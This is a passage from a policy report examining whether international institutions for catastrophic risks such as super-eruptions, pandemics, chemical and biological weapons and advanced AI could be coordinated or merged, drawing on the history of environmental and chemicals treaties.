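Volcanoes get much less attention than asteroids, although super-eruptions are far more frequent than globally catastrophic impacts. Rhodes and Kemp put the rates at about one super-eruption every 17,000 years and one such impact every several hundred thousand years. A scientific association links 80 volcano observatories in 33 countries, but there is no standard international alert scale, and one shared database lets contributors hold back new data for two years. Volcanoes may get less attention partly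 because a space mission could deflect an asteroid, while nobody knows how to stop an eruption.

Climate change has the opposite problem, with many institutions but little provision for the worst outcomes. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate system, such as the loss of an ice sheet, becomes hard to reverse. Rhodes and Kemp found no procedure in the main climate treaties for responding rapidly if a tipping point seemed close. According to a summary by the World Academy of Art and Science, the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 risk report still drew this contrast between asteroids and tipping points.

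A nuclear war, a large asteroid and a super-eruption could all darken the sky, cool the planet and ruin harvests for years. The institutions for each hazard mostly leave that aftermath to general disaster bodies. The main one is the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which oversees the Sendai Framework, a non-binding plan for 2015 to 2030. UNDRR and the framework both focus on natural disasters well below the catastrophic scale.

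The survey's best support for a shared institution is that a single plan for feeding people after a failed harvest could work for all three hazards. Prevention offers much less to share, since arms inspectors and astronomers need different skills and kinds of access.

### Assessing risks and looking ahead

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) argued that the UN should pay more attention to existential risks, those that threaten human survival or civilization. They searched the UN's digital library and found 97 mentions of such risks, of which 67 (69 per cent) concerned nuclear war.

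The count measures how UN documents describe risks, not how much work the UN does on them. WHO staff can spend years preparing for pandemics without calling them existential. Still, the count suggests that governments seldom discuss these dangers as a group. Boyd and Wilson wanted international efforts on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and super-eruptions comparable to those on nuclear war and asteroids. Governments could make those efforts through separate bodies, so this is an argument for filling gaps more than for a merger.

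The United States has tried assessing catastrophic risks together at the national level. A 2022 law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. For this assessment, RAND (2024) summarized what researchers knew about six hazards, including AI and asteroids. An international office could do the same without taking any work from WHO or the nuclear inspectors, though it would depend on them for information that governments may want to keep secret.

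UNDRR has begun some of this work. It had already defined a set of hazards with the International Science Council (ISC), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, and in 2023 the two published a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. UNDRR and ISC also commissioned a review, in collaboration with the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute, a Geneva organization that works on long-term governance. Common definitions make hazards easier to compare, but this research gives UNDRR no authority over the bodies that manage them.

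Foresight means looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Several national governments already do this, and Rhodes and Kemp suggested collecting their results so analysts could compare them across countries and over time. In 2019 the heads of the UN agencies were considering how to use foresight in their work. An umbrella body could collect the governments' foresight studies while leaving each government to run its own.

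Rhodes and Kemp also raised the possibility of a coordinating body for the whole UN system. They recommended first studying where action on one catastrophic risk might make another worse. They thought the body "could be a useful resource" if such conflicts existed. Solar geoengineering is a likely example, since a country might use it to limit extreme warming but create a new danger for its neighbours. The proposal is only a sketch, and it resembles the Environment Management Group more than a WEO.

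Other calls are vaguer still. In the foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022*, the foundation's director, Jens Orback, asked for "new forms of global governance" that would deal with several risks together, but he did not describe an organization.

### The Emergency Platform

The most developed proposal came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for an Emergency Platform to respond once a crisis has begun. He first suggested it in 2021, according to Kosolapova, a policy adviser at IISD, and set it out more fully in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). A complex global shock is a crisis, such as Covid-19, whose effects spread across many countries and sectors.

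The platform was a set of agreed procedures that the UN could activate when needed. Despite its name, it "would not be a standing body or entity", according to the United Nations abstract. If a volcanic eruption ruined harvests on several continents, the World Food Programme would deal with food aid, weather agencies with forecasts and development banks with money. The platform would bring them together with governments for the length of the crisis, and each would still answer to its own members. It would not work on preventing the crisis.

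Governments had to settle who could activate the protocols. If the Secretary-General could do it alone, the UN might organize a response that a state opposed. If the Security Council had to agree, any of its five permanent members could block activation. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024), written shortly before governments met to finish the text, listed activation as one of three unresolved problems, along with money and the poor state of international cooperation. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, also expected disputes over which crises would count as complex global shocks.

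The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, has a weaker provision. Under Action 54(a), the Secretary-General is to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, in consultation with member states. He must stay within existing authorities and avoid duplicating the work of the UN's main organs, the specialized agencies and the bodies that coordinate humanitarian aid. The provision does not mention a platform or any protocols.

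His office set up an internal task team by April 2025. By the end of June it had prepared a short paper that mapped the existing arrangements and defined the main terms, and it planned to consult governments in the last quarter of the year. This work helped the UN understand its own emergency arrangements better but gave it no new power to use them.

### Standards and enforcement

Proposals for standards usually deal with one hazard at a time. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research group at Oxford, argued that a lack of agreed norms might be holding back safe research on climate engineering. It also wanted countries to hold joint exercises for engineered pandemics, because most planning was national and assumed modest outbreaks. A single body could publish guidance on both, but climate scientists would have to write one set and disease experts the other.

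The UN Security Council already comes closest to enforcing rules across several hazards. Its Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and a committee monitors what members do. The resolution does not regulate governments' own nuclear arsenals, and any of the Council's five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto an attempt to extend it.

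The Global Environment Agency would have binding powers too, but only over environmental matters. The broader proposals stop well short of binding powers, and none of those detailed enough to judge would absorb an existing treaty or organization.

| Proposal | What it would coordinate | What it would leave alone | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| More UN attention to neglected risks (Boyd and Wilson) | International efforts on each neglected hazard | Existing work on nuclear war and asteroids | An argument, not a design |
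| UN-wide coordinating body (Rhodes and Kemp) | Action on one risk that affects another | The treaties and agencies for each hazard | A conditional suggestion |
| UNDRR's research with the ISC | Definitions and scientific knowledge | Decisions on prevention and response | Published research |
| Emergency Platform (2023) | The response to a major crisis while it lasts | Prevention and agencies' mandates | A detailed brief that governments did not adopt |
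| Pact for the Future (2024) | UN bodies' response, within their present powers | The UN's main organs and specialized agencies | Adopted; initial studies finished in 2025 |
| "Multi-risk" governance (Global Challenges Foundation) | Several risks together | Not specified | An appeal |

### Treaties for single hazards

Governments can also write a treaty for each gap. Rhodes and Kemp recommend exploring "tail risk treaties", under which countries would quickly step up action when warning signs of a catastrophe appeared. For example, governments might agree now to double their emission cuts if scientists found that a specific ice sheet had become unstable. They would not have to start negotiating during the emergency, but they would have to agree beforehand on what counted as a warning and who would certify it. This too is an idea for further study and has no draft text.

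The WHO Pandemic Agreement is an example of the single-hazard route. Governments began the talks because of Covid-19 and took more than three years to finish the main text. A committee of WHO's assembly approved it on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it the next day (PAHO, 2025). Russia, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Iran and Israel were among the countries that abstained (SDG Knowledge Hub, 2025).

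The agreement covers prevention, preparation and access to vaccines, tests and treatments. It did not need a new organization because WHO's assembly could already adopt treaties. The International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on the spread of disease, remain in force, and WHO (2025) emphasized their role when it adopted the agreement. A separate convention still covers biological weapons. One clause, quoted by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, denies WHO authority over national laws and policies.

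Negotiators postponed the hardest question, how to share the benefits of pathogen samples, to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). A poor country may send a sample of a new virus abroad, where a company uses it to make a vaccine, and then have to wait behind richer buyers for doses. Countries had already quarrelled over influenza samples, and the system for sharing them broke down in 2006 and 2007. WHO's members repaired it partly by creating central stocks of vaccines and treatments for developing countries.

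Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries now want companies and laboratories to accept legally binding contracts when they receive a pathogen or its genetic sequence. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, negotiators had two rival plans for the system in July 2026, one from the African countries and one from the European Union.

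The agreement cannot take effect without the annex (Reuters, 2026). Governments missed their first deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended that November without a final text, though the Brazilian co-chair said there had been significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators planned three more rounds before WHO's assembly meets in May 2027, more than seven years after Covid-19 began to spread. If the assembly adopts the annex, 60 countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect (Taipei Times, 2025).

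## Which lessons carry over from environmental treaties to catastrophic risk

An umbrella body for catastrophic risks would run into some of the obstacles that stopped a WEO, and others that environment ministries seldom face, such as military secrecy. The regimes that govern these risks have never been merged, so the judgements below on whether they would be easier or harder to merge than environmental treaties are inferences from their rules and recent history.

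### Existing organizations and empty fields

The established regimes would be harder to merge than MEAs because several have their own organizations. Most environmental COPs use staff from UNEP or another host and can change hosts by an ordinary decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), by contrast, creates the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty text published on Lewik names the organization's governing bodies, includes international verification in its purpose and sets its seat in The Hague.

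Changing any of this would take an amendment. Under *CWC Treaty Article 15*, a majority of all parties must vote for an amendment, no party may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. With 193 members, 97 votes in favour would be enough if everyone else abstained, but a single no vote would block the amendment even if the other 192 members supported it. One advantage over the Basel Convention's rule is that an amendment takes effect for all members at once, so some countries would not be following the old text while others followed the new one.

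A new body could more easily take on fields that have no main organization, such as volcanic winter, civilian geoengineering or very capable AI, because nobody would lose staff or authority. But it would have no existing commitments to administer in those fields and might do little at first besides research. UNEP got governments to negotiate agreements whose COPs then operated independently of it, which suggests that the founders of a new body should settle early who will control any later treaties. They could have the body's own assembly adopt and oversee later agreements, as the ILO does with labour conventions.

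### Members, secrecy and inspections

Differences in membership numbers are less of a problem than they were for the chemicals treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 parties, according to a background document by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), and the OPCW has 193 members. The Rotterdam Convention had over 30 fewer parties than either of the other two chemicals treaties when their parties agreed to share a head in 2010.

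But which states are missing matters more. Israel has not signed or ratified the BWC, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it. Members of a waste treaty can refuse to trade waste with a country that stays out, but when a country stays out of a weapons treaty, its neighbours may be reluctant to accept stricter limits themselves. Syria belongs to the CWC, so a merged body would have inspectors working in a country that had not accepted half of the rules.

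Secrecy also makes these regimes harder to merge. Environmental secretariats mostly struggle with reports that are late, incomplete or in the wrong format, whereas arms inspectors must expect deliberate concealment. Inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. A body that held information about such weapons could not put it in a database open to the members of every treaty. It would need separate access rules for much of its work, and its departments might still work separately after a merger.

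Another obstacle to merging the BWC with the OPCW is that only the OPCW has inspectors. A BWC party that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Governments that want to keep inspectors out of their biological laboratories would have good reason to oppose a merger. The chemicals treaties did not have this problem because none of them has inspectors.

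### Shared science and office costs

The science overlaps enough to justify cooperation. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, falls under both the BWC and the CWC, and a laboratory that can identify it is useful to doctors as well as inspectors. BWC parties also agreed to exchange information every year on subjects including disease outbreaks and vaccine factories, both of which concern WHO too.

A common form might save small countries some work and lead more of them to report. The exchange has drawn at most 113 reports in a year, from about 60 per cent of the parties. But it also covers military programmes for defence against biological weapons. Governments might delay telling WHO about an outbreak if they thought the report could lead to an accusation about weapons. Combining these reports would therefore be riskier than combining those on waste and chemicals.

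A merger would save less on administration than it did for the chemicals treaties, at least for the BWC. The BWC's support unit has only four staff and sits inside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The UN in Geneva already reports on the finances of four disarmament conventions together, according to UNODA's *Latest Information*. Even if a merger removed all four posts, the saving would be small compared with the OPCW's budget of €83 million.

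The OPCW's finances also show a danger in sharing a budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organization was missing a quarter of its money in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid in full. By October the United States had paid 20 per cent of its €17 million share, according to The Times of Israel. The unpaid €13.6 million was about 16 per cent of the OPCW's budget. The organization had already used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause its operations in December.

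If several treaties shared one budget, a large payer could disrupt all of them by withholding a single contribution. Pooling would help if a government objected to only one treaty, because money from the others could cover the gap for a while. Compulsory dues, which advocates of a WEO wanted for UNEP, did not protect the OPCW.

### Who gains

So far, rich and poor countries do not seem to agree more easily on preventing catastrophes than they did on the environment, even though everyone gains from prevention. The BWC, for example, bans weapons but also promises its members access to biology for peaceful purposes. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, describes a long dispute over this promise. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves which equipment and materials to sell, and importing countries want to be able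 to challenge a refusal. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that no institution settles what the promise requires, so each state interprets it for itself.

Governments in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) talks are negotiating two new, linked mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international assistance, and delegates have arranged the two decisions to mirror each other. India said the assistance fund was originally meant to rely on compulsory contributions, but negotiators made them voluntary to get closer to consensus.

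The talks on sharing pathogen samples have followed a similar pattern. The African Group wants countries or regions to keep control of samples and data, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. A manufacturer would need one contract with a country or regional hub for access, and another with WHO on sharing the benefits. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. Developing countries had a similar worry about UNEP's voluntary funding. Asteroids are probably an exception, since a successful deflection would not leave governments a scarce product to divide.

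### Applying the chemicals steps to three regimes

The chemicals treaties moved towards a joint secretariat in stages. As a thought experiment, the table below applies those stages to the BWC, the CWC and WHO's International Health Regulations (IHR).

| Step | BWC | CWC | IHR | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the staff in one city | Geneva | The Hague, fixed by treaty | Geneva | At the CWC |
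| Set up a joint working group | Consensus | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Decision of WHO's assembly | At the BWC, if one party objects |
| Adopt matching decisions on shared services | Consensus | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Decision of WHO's assembly | At the BWC, or at confidential data |
| Hold meetings together | Three days a year | OPCW conference | Part of a meeting on all of WHO's work | Nowhere in law, but it would save little |
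| Appoint one head | UN staff | OPCW's own director | WHO's own director | At all three |

Sharing a location helped the chemicals treaties work together. According to IISD, Switzerland called for closer integration after the Rotterdam and Stockholm staff joined Basel's in Geneva in 2005. The Chemical Weapons Convention's staff could not move to Geneva without a treaty amendment, but they could still cooperate from The Hague, so failing to move would not end efforts to integrate.

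In 2006 Switzerland, with support from Norway and Senegal, proposed a joint head for the chemicals treaties. Governments refused but agreed to a working group, and even that modest start required the three treaties' conferences of the parties to cooperate. If a similar proposal met an objection in the OPCW, members could overcome it, because *CWC Treaty Article 08* allows a two-thirds vote if 24 more hours of talks do not produce consensus. The BWC's members have no such option. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions of the BWC's working group, which has been discussing reforms since 2023.

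That group was close to a result in August 2026. Delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, but they could withdraw their agreement to any part if the whole failed. They had five working days left, in December. Leonardo Bencini, an Italian ambassador, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates were already privately discussing a move to a different forum, and Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Governments in this position are unlikely to take on a merger with two other regimes as well.

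If a joint group did meet, its report would have to pass three bodies. The chemicals COPs adopted their group's recommendations without substantive changes, according to the BRS Conventions' *History of the Synergies Process*. By contrast, a single BWC party could insist on a change, and the OPCW's members and WHO's assembly would then have to consider the text again. Training, laboratory methods and public scientific information would be the easiest services to share. Sharing inspection records would raise secrecy problems.

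Holding the meetings in the same place would help less than it did for the chemicals treaties. The chemicals COPs draw many of the same officials, but diplomats and defence experts usually handle weapons treaties while health ministries handle the IHR, so a small country might still have to send two people. The BWC's annual meeting also lasts only three days, so combining it with others would save little travel.

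Appointing a joint head is the hardest step because three organizations employ the staff. UNEP employed most of the people who worked on the chemicals treaties, and even so the FAO's office stayed separate. For these three regimes, the OPCW and WHO would each have to put some of their work under an executive they had not chosen. Inspections for biological weapons would be an even bigger change and would need a new agreement, and the last attempt to negotiate one ended in 2001.

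### Cihon, Maas and Kemp on central control of AI

Cihon and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a single organization should govern AI internationally, using the history of trade, the environment and other subjects as evidence. They treat centralization as a matter of degree and compare it with fragmentation on six criteria:

| Criterion | Main consideration | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | A central body has more influence over states and other organizations | Centralization |
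| Efficiency and participation | Fewer bodies mean fewer trips and less duplicate work | Centralization |
| Slowness and brittleness | A central body takes long to create and may not adapt | Fragmentation |
| Breadth and depth | Strict rules keep some states out, and wide membership weakens the rules | Fragmentation |
| Forum shopping | States can escape strict rules, but also escape a deadlock | Depends on the case |
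| Policy coordination | One body can prevent conflicts, but separate ones may coordinate by themselves | Depends on the case |

The paper does not weight its criteria, so they do not yield an answer. Its environmental evidence is also mixed, because governments resolved the conflict over HFCs, its main example, within an existing treaty.

The paper uses trade talks to support its warning about slowness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more members, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO.

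Cihon and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean that a central organization may be unable to adapt when conditions change, and that its failure would do more damage. One danger is capture, in which a company or government gains undue influence over the body that is supposed to regulate it. A single organization gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues cite corporate influence on WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having many bodies does not guarantee protection, though, because powerful companies and states can afford to send people to all of them.

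The other danger is lock-in, when governments find a poor design too hard to replace. In the 1990s, the ILO had great difficulty changing how it made rules. A failed organization for AI could discredit better proposals, and a weak one that survived could obstruct them. The three researchers call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". Their suggested remedies include an expiry date for the rules, regular renegotiation, and a small organization that adds tasks later.

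The BWC shows that a regime can be just as rigid without a central organization. Bencini said its members broke a 21-year deadlock in 2022 by putting verification back on the agenda. The working group's chair warned that some decisions might have to wait until 2032 unless the 2027 review conference could carry them out immediately. He also pointed to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. The delay comes from the consensus rule and the five-year gap between review conferences. The OPCW is a central organization for chemical weapons, and its members can vote every year.

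Lock-in would probably be more dangerous in a treaty on catastrophic risk than in most environmental treaties, because biology and AI change quickly and governments may not get a second chance after a serious mistake. The CWC reduces this danger somewhat by having a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. But any single party can block an amendment, so one party could keep a larger flaw in place for as long as it wanted.

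The paper illustrates the trade-off between breadth and depth with the Paris Agreement. Negotiators kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country left anyway. Talks on autonomous weapons are a more recent example. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not commit to a binding treaty. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines, but Cihon and colleagues note that the states with the most advanced technology have broadly opposed a ban.

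The paper concludes that a well-designed organization covering a coherent set of AI issues could help, but creating one is risky. For now, it recommends monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, work together and fill gaps. It also warns that a new structure might not address the real problem, which "may not be structural, but geopolitical". In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which can make binding rules.

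### Whether the politics would be different

If geopolitics was the real obstacle, the failure to create a WEO is weak evidence about whether a single organization would have worked. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl think the UN agencies needed consolidation when UNEP was founded in 1972, but that a more ambitious mandate "would have been politically impossible". Politics can change, especially after a disaster. Covid-19 led governments to adopt the Pandemic Agreement, although they did so through an existing body, WHO.

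Some obstacles to a World Environment Organization would matter less for a body on catastrophic risk. Tracking asteroids does not threaten any country's industrial growth, and no developing country hosts a UN headquarters for volcanic risk that it could lose to a new body. But powerful states would probably still be reluctant to accept outside control, and they have more at stake in nuclear weapons and AI than in wetland protection.

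The WTO is the main evidence that governments can overcome such reluctance. Cihon and colleagues describe how the GATT and many smaller trade agreements merged into one organization over several decades. Regional trade agreements still exist beside it. They add that the main economic institutions had the express support of the United States and may simply have institutionalized its power. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl similarly argue that the WTO stayed outside the UN to preserve the dominance of the major economic powers.

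Governments also had a strong reason to join the WTO, because a country outside it could not count on members' tariff limits, but an asteroid-defence organization would protect countries whether or not they joined. Members of other organizations could withhold vaccines, reactor technology or advanced computer chips from outsiders, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. It is therefore easier to imagine a body attracting members as the WTO did for pandemics, nuclear materials and AI than for asteroids or volcanoes. Poorer countries would probably resent such restrictions, given their complaints about access to vaccines.

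Neither precedent can show how likely an umbrella body is to succeed. The forty or so proposals for a WEO amount to one case, because much the same governments considered them at the UN with the same treaties in mind. Trade had a different result, but it also differed in several ways, including American support, the rewards of membership and the common origin of the main agreements, so comparing the two cases cannot show which difference mattered most.

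The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force and the OPCW began work in 1997, the same year that four countries proposed an environmental umbrella organization. Governments at that time were willing to create a new organization, even one with inspectors, for a single well-defined danger, and they did not have to merge any existing treaties to do it.
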